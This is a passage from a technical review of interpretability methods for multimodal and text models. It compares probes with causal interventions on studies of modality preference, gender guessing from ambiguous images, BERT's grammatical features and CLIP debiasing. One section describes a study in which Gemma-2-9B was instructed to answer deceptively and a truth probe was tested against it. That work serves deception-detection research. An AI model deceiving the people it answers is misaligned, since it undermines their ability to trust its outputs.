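- The image probes were consistently among the best. In Qwen2.5-Omni they peaked at about 80% when the image was a photograph.
- The text probes peaked about as high as the image probes in Gemma 4.
- The sound probes did worst in Gemma 4. They stayed near chance with real recordings and approached the others only with spoken statements.

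The weak result for sound may mean little, because only about 1% of Gemma 4's answers matched the sound in the tests with photographs and real recordings. That is about twenty of 2,000 examples, and the test set would contain about four of them.

### A cause of the choice or an early trace?

Most of the probes beat chance within the first two layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy was close to its final level within a few layers, while in Gemma 4 it kept rising and peaked in the middle to late layers. Piao and colleagues take this as evidence that preference is encoded early, but a probe at layer 2 could be detecting something that later causes the choice, a choice that is already forming, or something that is only correlated with the choice, such as the topic.

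A probe could score above chance by detecting only the topic of a question. Suppose that half the questions are about animals and half about emotions, and that the model follows the image for 80% of the animal questions and 40% of the emotion questions. A probe that detects only the topic predicts "image" for every animal question and "not image" for every emotion question. It is right in 80 of every 120 cases where the model follows the image and 60 of every 80 where it doesn't, for a balanced accuracy of 71%. Tri-PvP has four topics (animals, emotions, environments and musical instruments), and the researchers balanced the training and test data by label but not by topic. Control probes with labels shuffled within each topic would show how much of the accuracy the topic explains.

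Another test is to change only the order of the inputs. When the image and the sound were both statements, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image in 12.2% of cases if the image came first and 44.0% if it came last. If a probe's prediction for the same item changed along with the model's answer, topic could not be the explanation. The probe might still be detecting a by-product of the choice, and only changing the activations could rule that out. Piao and colleagues call for causal analysis of the representations.

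They did manage to change the preference, but only at the output. Their method computes the model's scores for the next word twice, once from the full input and once from only the sound and the question. It then combines them as

z = 1.5 · z_sound − 0.5 · z_full

When image and sound were both statements, this intervention reduced the share of Gemma 4's answers that followed the image from 74.9% to 38.8% and raised the share of "no bias" answers from 7.2% to 38.6%. It did not make the model follow the sound more. Because the intervention leaves the activations at the probed position unchanged, it cannot show whether those activations determine the model's choice.

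### Guessing gender when the picture does not show it

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) compared models' activations with their answers for a social cue, gender. They used an image generator to make over 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations, with faces hidden or missing, and a human annotator discarded any picture with visible signs of gender. They tested four open models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and InternVL2.5-8B.

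When asked only to describe what the person was doing, the models other than LLaVA almost never mentioned gender. The researchers then asked for a one-word guess, male or female. The table compares the share of "male" guesses with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
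| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

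These models guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, whereas a model that relied on employment rates would guess "female" for nearly all of them. Occupation did influence the guesses, as the figures for nurses and makeup artists show, but the models defaulted strongly to "male". They did not guess mostly "female" for any occupation in which most workers are men.

Some of this default may come from the question, which always named "male" first. Reversing the order would show how much. LLaVA's answers also depended heavily on the type of question. Its free descriptions of hairdressers mentioned a woman 27% of the time and a man 8% of the time, but 97% of its forced guesses were "male".

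### Scoring each patch

To see what the models associate with these pictures internally, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), which needs no labelled pictures. For each image patch t at layer ℓ, they

1. project the patch's activations into the space of the model's text vectors, using an existing method called LatentLens,
2. find the k = 20 closest words in a list of female and male words such as "mother" and "he",
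3. average the labels of those words, with g = +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one:

LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) Σ g_i, summed over the k closest words

If 14 of the 20 words are female, the score is (14 − 6)/20, or 0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of its patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

Several checks suggest that the score detects gender. Adding a man to a scene produced male scores at his position, adding a woman produced female ones, and pictures without people scored close to zero. Shuffling the labels of the words removed 98% of the signal. The score also changed by less than 15% when k was 10, 20 or 50. (The printed list has only 42 words, though. With k = 50 it would always give zero, so this check must have used a longer list.)

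The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on 200 pictures in which gender was visible. It was 97% accurate at layer 4 and 94.5% at layer 16. On the ambiguous pictures, its estimates correlated with LALS at 0.52, so the two measures share only about a quarter of their variation. The probe had learnt from visible signs of gender, which these pictures lack, while LALS can also respond to clothing and setting.

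Clothing colour is a cue to gender in Qwen2-VL's activations. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male score, and nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female score of nurses in blue. The published results for this test give only the scores, not the models' guesses, so they do not show that colour changes the answer.

### Is the female signal suppressed?

The scores followed three patterns across the layers. Scores for firefighters and similar occupations were male from the start and mostly became more so. Those for nurses and makeup artists became more female up to a peak, then less so, but stayed female. Those for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers were moderately female in the middle layers, then shifted sharply away from female, in some cases becoming male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe this as a filter in the late layers that lets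 male associations through and suppresses female ones.

A constant male default would produce the same three patterns without a filter. For example, if makeup artists, florists and firefighters have scores of +3, +1 and −2 in the middle layers, and later layers add −2 to each, the final scores are +1, −1 and −4. The female signal seems to shrink or vanish and the male one to grow, although every score shifted by the same amount. A constant default would also explain why no occupation had male scores in the middle layers but mostly "female" guesses.

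The language model could supply such a default. Marin-Llobet and colleagues instead conclude that the bias originates in the image encoder, because the female association of words such as "nurse" grew stronger in the late layers when they gave the model only the occupation's name. However, that test did not ask for a guess about an unseen person, and the layers in which the female scores fall belong to the language model. They also asked for a guess without any picture, which would measure the default directly, but do not report the results. Instruction tuning is probably not the original source of the decline, because the version of Qwen2-VL without it also showed a decline, though a milder one.

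The decline could also reflect a change in how the late layers encode gender. LALS compares activations with words by a fixed procedure, so it would miss gender information that had moved to other directions. But a change that affected both genders equally should have shrunk male scores too, so this explanation also requires some shift towards male words. A new probe trained on the last layers could test whether the gender information is still there. The researchers report probe results only for layers 4 and 16 and acknowledge that they have not tested how much the curves depend on LatentLens.

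It is also unclear whether the late scores affect the answer. LALS scores the image patches, but the model produces its answer from the last text position, which can receive information from the patches in earlier layers. Nothing uses the patches' activations after the final layer, so a fall in their scores at that point cannot cause a "male" answer, though a fall a few layers earlier might.

An ablation in the paper's appendix tests whether the female signal in the middle layers matters. The researchers took the average vector for female words minus the average for male words, scaled it to length one and called it d. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, they removed this direction from every image patch:

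h ← h − (h · d) d

LALS fell by 60% to 90% for the female-leaning occupations. The share of "female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 50% to 40% for librarians. With 20 pictures per occupation, these drops amount to seven pictures for nurses, four for preschool teachers and only two for librarians. The female signal therefore affects the answer to some extent, and the model guesses "male" more often when that signal is weakened. A default toward "male" from elsewhere in the model would have this effect.

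In the reverse experiment, the researchers added a female direction derived from pictures of visibly female and male people. Adding it in the middle layers of Qwen2-VL raised the share of "female" guesses from about 22% to 100% for three occupations, while a random direction of the same size changed almost nothing. Adding the female direction in the late layers had no effect, perhaps because the answer no longer depended on the patches by then. But activations are several times larger in those layers, so the addition may instead have been too small.

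## Interventions that test whether a model uses a cue

Researchers have four main ways to test what a model relies on, and each supports a different claim. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used one of them when they removed a gender direction from Qwen2-VL's activations.

### Four operations

Erasure removes the part of an activation vector h that lies along a direction w, often the weights of a probe:

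h' = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a probe that separates grass from sand has the weights w = (1, 1). A picture of a cow on grass gives h = (4, 2). Then w·h = 6 and w·w = 2, so

h' = (4, 2) − (6/2)(1, 1) = (1, −1)

The probe's score falls from 6 to 0. A picture of the same cow on sand gives (0, −2), with a score of −2, and erasure also moves it to (1, −1), so later layers can no longer distinguish the two backgrounds. Erasure moves a horse on grass from (1, 5) to (−2, 2), so the difference between cow and horse remains.

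Whether erasure changes the answer depends on what the later layers do. If they output "cow" whenever the first activation is larger than the second, erasure leaves the answer for the cow on grass unchanged, because the later layers did not use the background even though it was decodable. If they output "cow" only when the first activation exceeds 2, erasure changes the answer, because the first activation falls from 4 to 1. Such a change supports the claim that later layers use something that lies along w.

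However, erasing almost any direction can disturb a network. Under the rule that compares the two activations, for example, erasing the arbitrary direction (1, 0) turns (4, 2) into (0, 2) and changes "cow" to "horse". Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with random directions, matching the number of directions erased or the length of the steering vector. An effect counts as evidence about the cue only if it is clearly larger than the effect of the random directions.

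Ablation removes the contribution of a component, such as an attention head. If the head adds the vector a_k to the running total h, then

h' = h − a_k + c

where c is either zero or the head's average output. The average is usually the milder choice, since the head may never output zero by itself. If the answer changes, it depended on that component for these inputs, with the rest of the network left as it was.

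Patching copies activations from one input into the run of another. A researcher runs pictures A and B, then repeats the run for A with h_A replaced by h_B at one layer and position:

h'_A = h_B

Let m be the log-odds of "five" over "four" when the model counts a dog's legs. Suppose m is −3 for a picture of a four-legged dog, +1 for a five-legged one, and 0 for the four-legged dog after patching in activations from the five-legged picture. The patch has moved m by (0 + 3)/(1 + 3), or three-quarters of the difference. The resulting claim is that the patched activations carry enough of the difference between the two pictures to move the answer that far. Huang and Chang transplanted activations between pictures in this way in their study of counting.

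Steering adds a vector s with strength a:

h' = h + a·s

Researchers usually compute the direction s by subtracting the average activation under one condition from the average under another. If shifting the activations along s changes the model's answer, this shows that s can affect the answer, but not that the model uses s without the intervention.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether BERT, a text-only language model, relies on grammatical information when it predicts words. Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. They therefore trained a probe, erased its directions, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probe was hardly more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

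The table gives the results for BERT's final activations. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
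| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries (where phrases start and end) more accurately than grammatical relations, yet erasing the boundaries did not hurt task performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundaries clearly show that information can be decodable without being used.

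"Unused" here describes only the computation after the erasure. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In a second experiment, BERT had to predict words hidden from it, and erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task as well as the layer.

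In the first row, erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and the random control, which removed 738 random directions, was almost as destructive. With hidden words, both removals left an accuracy of 4.67%, which is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The result for twelve parts of speech is much more convincing, because erasing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by less than five.

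### What a probe weights and what drives the answer

A probe may detect a property that the model uses and still give most of its weight to the wrong parts of the activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, another text-only language model. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and studied an existing probe for truth.

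They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations at layer 20 in terms of 16,384 features. For each feature i, with activation f_i and direction d_i, they computed two scores:

- the feature's alignment with the probe's weights, |w·d_i|
- the sensitivity of the model's answer to the feature, measured by how much a small change in f_i would alter the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False"

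The 100 highest features by each score had only twelve in common, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed sets of features by subtracting their contributions:

h' = h − Σ f_i d_i

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both scores flipped 13.0% of the answers between "True" and "False". Removing 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6.1%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1.0%. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both scores flipped 26.9%. When the researchers chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the three groups kept the same order, but the gap between the first two was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

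Part of this advantage is built in, because one of the two scores already measures how sensitive the answer is to a feature. The small effect of the features that only the probe weighted is more informative. It is probably due partly to |w·d_i| ignoring how active a feature is, since a feature that is nearly always zero contributes little however large its weight. When Tiwari and colleagues chose sixteen features using activation as well as weight, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. The probe's weights were therefore a useful guide to what the model used only when combined with activation.

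The flips also show that a causal feature is easy to misname. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way, and the model did not become more truthful. The features pushed it towards saying "True" regardless of whether a statement was true. A direction that looks like "texture" in a vision-language model could likewise favour certain answers, so an intervention should include pictures in which the cue points to different answers.

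### Decodable directions in multimodal models

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* gives evidence from text-only tests of models trained on images. For ten versions of such models, the researchers computed a direction v from the average activation for images to the average for text, then erased v fully or in part.

In Chameleon-7B, erasing v at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a spatial task, following written directions around a grid, and raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Because v might hold a larger share of each activation vector than a random direction does, the researchers also tested directions whose erasure removed as much as erasing v. Over the first eight layers, erasing v hurt the spatial task by 15.2 points more than the logic task, while the average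 difference for the matched directions was −1.9 points.

In Chameleon-7B, the probe and the intervention worked best at the same layer. Their results did not match in BAGEL, which has one pathway for interpreting images and another for generating them. On the interpreting pathway, a probe limited to the direction between images and text reached 73% accuracy, but erasing that direction did not reduce performance on spatial problems more than on logical ones. Erasing the corresponding direction for the generating pathway reduced performance on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on logical ones.

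This mismatch is between directions and pathways, whereas the one in Huang and Chang's counting network was between layers. In both cases, choosing where to intervene by probe accuracy alone would have failed.

### Heads that favour the image or the caption

Attention heads are natural places to look for a preference between image and text, because they move information between positions. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked the models either what was in the image or what the caption said. Each question has a right answer, unlike in many tests of conflict. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had particular trouble reporting the caption.

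After the early layers, linear probes recovered the classes named by both sources with high accuracy, whichever source the question asked about. The errors therefore did not come from a failure to encode either source. The researchers then clustered the final activations without labels and measured how much more closely the clusters matched the source the question asked about than the other source. This difference had a correlation of 0.94 with model accuracy across models, datasets and questions. A property can therefore be decoded with high accuracy even when it contributes little to the main structure of the activations.

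To test the causes, they took one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL and multiplied its output at the last position of the prompt by a number α between −10 and 10. They used 100 conflicting image-caption pairs from Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of common objects, and found three kinds of head. A "router" head favours whichever source the question asks about, while image heads favour the image and caption heads favour the caption regardless of the question. The table shows accuracy with one head of each kind amplified tenfold.

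| Question about | Head amplified | Pascal VOC | CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | CUB-Color (colours of birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 91.7% | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| Image | Router | 95.2% | 44.5% | 60.8% |
| Image | Image head | 96.3% | 47.5% | 63.1% |
| Image | Caption head | 73.5% | 24.8% | 40.3% |
| Caption | None | 86.0% | 98.3% | 78.1% |
| Caption | Router | 92.3% | 98.1% | 73.2% |
| Caption | Image head | 55.0% | 90.5% | 43.5% |
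| Caption | Caption head | 96.3% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

The image and caption heads kept their roles on all four datasets not used to find them, including two that the table leaves out. This is good evidence that the heads' roles don't depend on one collection of photographs. The router head transferred less well and lowered accuracy on captions about bird colours.

Qwen2.5-VL got more than half of the CIFAR-10 image questions wrong even with the image head at ten times its normal strength, so that head cannot account for all of the model's preference for captions on those images.

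### Heads that settle conflicts between image and knowledge

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that determine whether a model relies on a picture or a remembered fact. They paired strange pictures with unfinished sentences, such as a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". After removing ambiguous cases, they had 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma3-12B.

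Without the picture, both models continued with "moon". With it, LLaVA-NeXT favored the usual word over the pictured one in only 27% of cases, and Gemma3 did so in 18% or 24% (the paper gives both figures). With five-legged dogs, by contrast, the models mostly followed the remembered fact. The altered detail is much easier to see in the sentence-completion test, which also does not require counting.

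The researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output to see whether it favoured the usual word or the pictured one. They selected the twenty heads that most strongly favoured each, nearly all in the late layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the pictured word gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for the average head.

They then changed both groups at once, at the last position:

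- for heads that favour the picture, attention to the image × (1 − λ)
- for heads that favour knowledge, attention to the text × (1 + λ)

A positive λ raised the share of usual words from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and to 83% in Gemma3. A negative λ lowered it to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. Applying the same change to 100 random heads had no substantial effect. Because the intervention changed both groups together, we cannot tell from these figures how much each group contributes.

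Ortu and colleagues also checked whether they had merely damaged the models' vision. On POPE, a test of whether models can tell if an object is in a picture, weakening the picture-favouring heads left accuracy unchanged, whereas removing the picture reduced it to chance. The heads are therefore not needed for simple recognition. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the search and intervention on a separate collection of more realistic pictures. This confirms the procedure, but because they searched for the heads again, it is a weaker test of the individual heads than Hua and colleagues' transfer between datasets.

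The same heads indicated which parts of the picture mattered. When the researchers blanked the patches these heads attended to most, LLaVA-NeXT returned to the usual word in up to about 80% of cases. Blanking the same number of random patches made little difference.

### Pixels Versus Priors

Steering can change how a model resolves a similar conflict without a search for attention heads. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) edited pictures to give familiar objects the wrong colour or relative size, such as a blue strawberry or a fly larger than a strawberry. Their dataset has 575 pictures altered for colour and 877 for size. They asked about either "this" strawberry or "most" strawberries, so the wording determined whether the picture or general knowledge gave the right answer.

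LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, all with about 7 billion parameters, correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about "this" object. With normal pictures, they also did well on questions about "most" objects. When the picture was altered to show, for example, a blue strawberry, accuracy on the "most" questions about colour fell from 84–87% to 38–47%, because the altered colour affected the models' answers about strawberries in general.

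To build a steering vector for each layer, the researchers showed the same altered picture with both questions and averaged the difference in activations at the last text position:

s_image = mean(h_this − h_most)

They added this vector at several neighbouring layers to make the model rely more on the picture, and subtracted it to make the model rely more on its knowledge. The table gives the share of wrong answers that steering changed to the intended answer.

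| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards knowledge | Size, towards picture | Size, towards knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

These effects are large, and the difference between the two directions appears in all three models. But the table covers only questions that a model first answered wrongly, so accuracy started at zero, and the results leave out any right answers that steering made wrong. The main experiments also lack a comparison with random vectors of equal length and a test on a second dataset, and the steering vectors came from the same collection of pictures used for testing.

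On the colour task, changing "most" to "this" in the question modestly raised LLaVA-NeXT's attention to the image, and the steering vector raised it far more. When Golovanevsky and colleagues steered towards knowledge, the activations moved along a path that did not align well with the activations for the "most" question. Steering made the model give the intended answer more often, but possibly through a different internal process from the one the question's wording triggers.

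### Steering preferences between image and text

*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to images paired with contradictory text. Its benchmark, MC², has 2,000 such pairs, and the models could answer more than 95% of the questions from either the image or the text alone. Most of the models favoured the text, while several versions of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 favoured the image.

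The researchers also retrained three models on examples where the sources conflicted and the labelled answer went against the model's existing preference. The preference moved further when these examples made up a larger share of the training data. This is direct evidence that later training data can set a model's preference between sources, but it does not show where the original preference came from.

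For steering, they instructed a model to rely on the text or on the image and averaged the difference between the resulting activations. They then added the vector at one layer each time the model produced a token. These are the shares of all answers that matched the intended source:

| Model | Intended source | No steering | Best prompting method | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text | 35.4% | 61.1% | 63.6% |
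| InternVL3-8B | Text | 20.9% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image | 15.3% | 34.2% | 48.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Image | 37.5% | 53.1% | 57.1% |

Steering beat the best prompt in every case, but the difference was clear only for Qwen2-VL. Steering was compared with prompts, not random vectors, so the results are stronger evidence that steering is effective than that the model normally uses this direction.

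The effect carried over to other tests. On PhD, a benchmark that adds false text to questions about pictures, steering Qwen2-VL towards the image raised average accuracy from 6.0% to 18.4%. More than two-thirds of that gain came from questions about which objects were present, where accuracy rose from 8.0% to 51.5%. Accuracy fell from 6.0% to 5.0% on counting questions and did not change on questions about attributes such as colour. A stronger preference for the image helps only if the model can read the required detail from it. On tests of mathematical, counting and spatial reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL scored about two to three points higher with steering than with a prompt that asked for the same preference.

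### Adding a visual concept

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, steered models with concepts instead of sources. For each concept, such as "cat" or "cartoon", they took 100 pairs of pictures with and without it, averaged the difference in activations, and added the result to the model's activations while it processed another input. This main method trains no classifier, despite the word "probing" in the title. They tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

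An intervention succeeded if the model mentioned the added concept. At the best layer, the average success rate was 75% for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract ideas such as justice. The researchers also measured how evenly success was spread across the layers, from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (equal in every layer). Objects scored 0.07, so adding them worked in only a few layers, while styles scored 0.34 and abstract ideas 0.43.

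The visual style category includes texture, so the category's low success rate is relevant to how models use shape and texture. But whether a model mentions a cue is an imperfect sign of whether it relies on that cue. A model can describe a drawing of a cat without commenting on its style, even if the style affects which animal it recognises. Testing a texture vector on repainted pictures would be better, because if the vector mattered, it would change the class the model names.

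A model may describe a steered concept without acting on it. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues added a vector for auxiliary lines, the extra lines people draw to solve geometry problems. This made words for relations, such as "parallel", more likely, but not words for actions, such as "connect". Accuracy rose by no more than 1.6 points in the best-performing model. They interpret this to mean that the models detect the lines but do not treat them as steps towards a solution.

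### Objections and replies

A common objection to interventions is that they push activations outside their normal range, so the answer reflects a state the network never enters by itself. In the modality-preference experiments, for example, Zhang and colleagues scale their steering vector to the average length of the activations it modifies. If the vector is perpendicular to an activation of that length, adding it makes the activation 1.4 times as long and turns it by 45°. Larger vectors produced repetitive, meaningless text. Deng, Ju and colleagues found that success collapsed in the last layers when they multiplied their concept vectors by five, although the output increasingly resembled the concept.

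Researchers can respond by varying the intervention's strength and reporting the smallest change that works. Tiwari and colleagues' most effective sets of features removed only about 6% of the activations' length on average, and the model still always answered "True" or "False". Answering in the right format is weak evidence that the output was normal, but the probabilities of other words also changed little. Patching uses activations from a real picture instead of invented values, but the combination can still be unnatural because the rest of the network is processing a different picture.

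A second difficulty is that null results can be misleading, because a model may use a component even if ablating it has no visible effect. Suppose two heads each supply one unit of evidence for "cow", and one unit is enough for the model to give that answer. Ablating either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, but ablating both would change it.

The usual remedy for duplication is to remove several components together, as Ortu and colleagues did with their groups of twenty heads. The study of vision-shaped thinking found a possible case of duplication in Emu3. Erasing the direction in the early layers or the late layers did almost the same damage across tasks (correlation 0.97), which suggests two copies of the information. For this model, the main experiment weakened the direction in both places.

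Other components may also respond to an intervention. When Deng, Ju and colleagues subtracted an object's vector, the models mentioned the object much less, but an internal measure of support for its name rose sharply in the deeper layers. They suggest that attention compensated by drawing more on the picture, but acknowledge that they inferred this from the outputs. Their measure also varies by more than twenty orders of magnitude between models and concepts, which makes the rise hard to interpret. Testing the explanation would require recording attention to the object's patches during the intervention and then blocking that attention.

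Erasure can also remove information that merely correlates with the intended cue. In the invented example of furry animals on grass and scaly ones on sand, a probe for texture might learn a direction that mixes texture with background. Erasing that direction could change the model's answer because it removes information about the background. Erasing a random direction as a control would not reveal this problem, because a random direction captures neither texture nor background.

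Elazar and colleagues devised a control for this problem. After erasing a property from BERT, they supplied its correct value as an extra input and retrained the final prediction step. If the loss of that property explained the damage, performance should recover. Accuracy returned to between 92.7% and 97.3% for five of the six properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed something else. Retraining can improve performance by three to four points even when nothing is missing, so a full recovery is slightly weaker evidence that only the target property was lost. For texture, a researcher could also train the probe on pictures whose backgrounds are balanced across textures, then check that background can still be decoded after the erasure.

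The last objection, which is specific to steering, is that a vector may control the answer even though the model never normally uses it. Suppose a model answers "cow" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 3, but h₂ is zero for every real picture. Adding (0, 5) to (h₁, h₂) makes the model answer "cow" every time, but h₂ doesn't influence its answers to real pictures because it never varies across them.

Erasure would reveal this case, since removing h₂ changes nothing. Erasure can also have an effect where steering does not. In Chameleon-7B, erasing the direction between images and text badly damaged spatial reasoning, but adding a constant amount of it to every token gave no reliable benefit. The researchers conclude that the information lies in how the amount varies from token to token. Restoring some of the direction one layer after erasing it recovered 8.0 points.

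A closer test of normal use would change the cue's direction only by an amount that occurs in real pictures. For the cow on grass, a researcher could replace the grass score with the score of the same cow on sand:

h' = h_grass + ((w·h_sand − w·h_grass) / w·w) w

In the two-dimensional example, the score changes from 6 to −2, and (4, 2) becomes (0, −2), the activation for the cow on sand. In a real network, the activations for the two pictures would also differ along other directions, which this intervention doesn't change. If the answer still changes, and matched changes along random directions don't have the same effect, the model probably relies on the edited direction for ordinary pictures of cows.

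## From diagnosis to debiasing

If a researcher has found the direction that makes a model answer "cow" when a picture contains grass, removing that direction should improve accuracy on horses on grass and cows on beaches, with little loss on other pictures. Debiasing therefore tests the diagnosis as well as repairing the model. It can fail even when the diagnosis is right, because the removal may be too crude or the cue may have been useful. It can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example if the edit also strengthens the evidence for the animal.

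### Why average accuracy is a poor test

Waterbirds has four groups of pictures, because each of its two kinds of bird appears against both land and water. A model that relies on the background does well on the two groups where the background matches the bird and badly on the other two. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, measured both kinds of accuracy for several classifiers. These are three of their results with a ViT-B/16 encoder:

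| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 72.1% | 49.7% |
| Small network trained on CLIP's image vectors | 78.5% | 35.2% |
| CLIP with edited attention heads | 74.6% | 73.3% |

Choosing by average accuracy alone would favor the trained network, even though it classifies barely a third of the worst group correctly. The network learned to use the background because the background usually matches the bird in the development data. Only 240 of the 4,795 pictures available for development show a bird against the "wrong" background, compared with half of the test pictures.

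Training of this kind does not always reduce worst-group accuracy. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.5% to 62.5%, but average accuracy reached 86.3%, so the average still greatly overstated performance on the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy is also limited because someone has to define the groups. Researchers who don't suspect that a model relies on the background won't sort the pictures by background, so the weakness stays hidden.

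### Finding a bias that nobody has named

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is an early test of whether explanations can reveal an unsuspected cue. The researchers planted artificial signals in training pictures so that they knew what their classifiers relied on. They tried three kinds of explanation: highlighting the important pixels, measuring sensitivity to named concepts, and listing the most influential training examples. These mostly failed when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the signal had no visible outline, such as a blurred background. Some pixel highlights also pointed to a planted signal that the classifier did not use.

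Later methods search the network for components that matter to an answer but have little to do with its meaning. In *From What to How* (2025), Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues broke CLIP's activations into sparse-autoencoder features. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and compared the pictures that activate the feature with the meaning of the class. A feature that contributes strongly but does not fit the class may be a spurious cue. They found more than 220 failure cases, some involving words printed in the picture or artefacts of the dataset.

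A search like this only identifies candidate features. A feature for snow may fit the meaning of "polar bear" badly and still be reasonable evidence that one is present. The estimate of its contribution is also approximate, so a researcher would still need to remove the feature and see what changes.

### Four ways to remove a background cue

Methods for removing a known cue from CLIP differ mainly in whether they take out features, whole attention heads, parts of the final image vector, or directions inside a head.

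Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed features. They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of a ViT-B/32 encoder and split the training pictures by whether the misleading cue was present. For each layer they selected every feature j for which

mean f_j (cue present) > mean f_j (cue absent) + τ

where f_j is the feature's activation and τ is a threshold. They then set the selected features to zero. Under a rule that favoured both overall and worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. When they allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% in accuracy, it reached 36.6%.

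The same method worked better on CelebA, where the task was to classify gender and the misleading cue was blond hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, or to 86.7% under the looser rule. All these figures come from the best of twelve layers, so they somewhat overstate the method's effect. When Joseph and colleagues removed ordinary units of the network in the same way, the gain was about one point at most on CelebA and zero on Waterbirds. The weak result on Waterbirds may mean that background information is spread over many features and layers, so removing a few features from one layer leaves most of it in place.

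Yeo and colleagues edited attention heads with a method they call Locate-Then-Correct. It relies on the fact that CLIP's image vector is a sum of contributions, many of them from attention heads. For a head that contributes the vector a_k, its support for the right answer is

a_k · (t_right − t_wrong)

where t_right and t_wrong are the text vectors of the two classes. The researchers took the pictures with mismatched backgrounds and compared those that CLIP got wrong with those it got right. They treated heads that stood out in the errors as carriers of the shortcut, and heads that stood out in the correct answers as carriers of the bird.

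The correction has two parts. The shortcut heads are set to their average output. For the bird heads, GPT-4o lists visual differences between the two kinds of bird, CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction u, and the head's output z becomes

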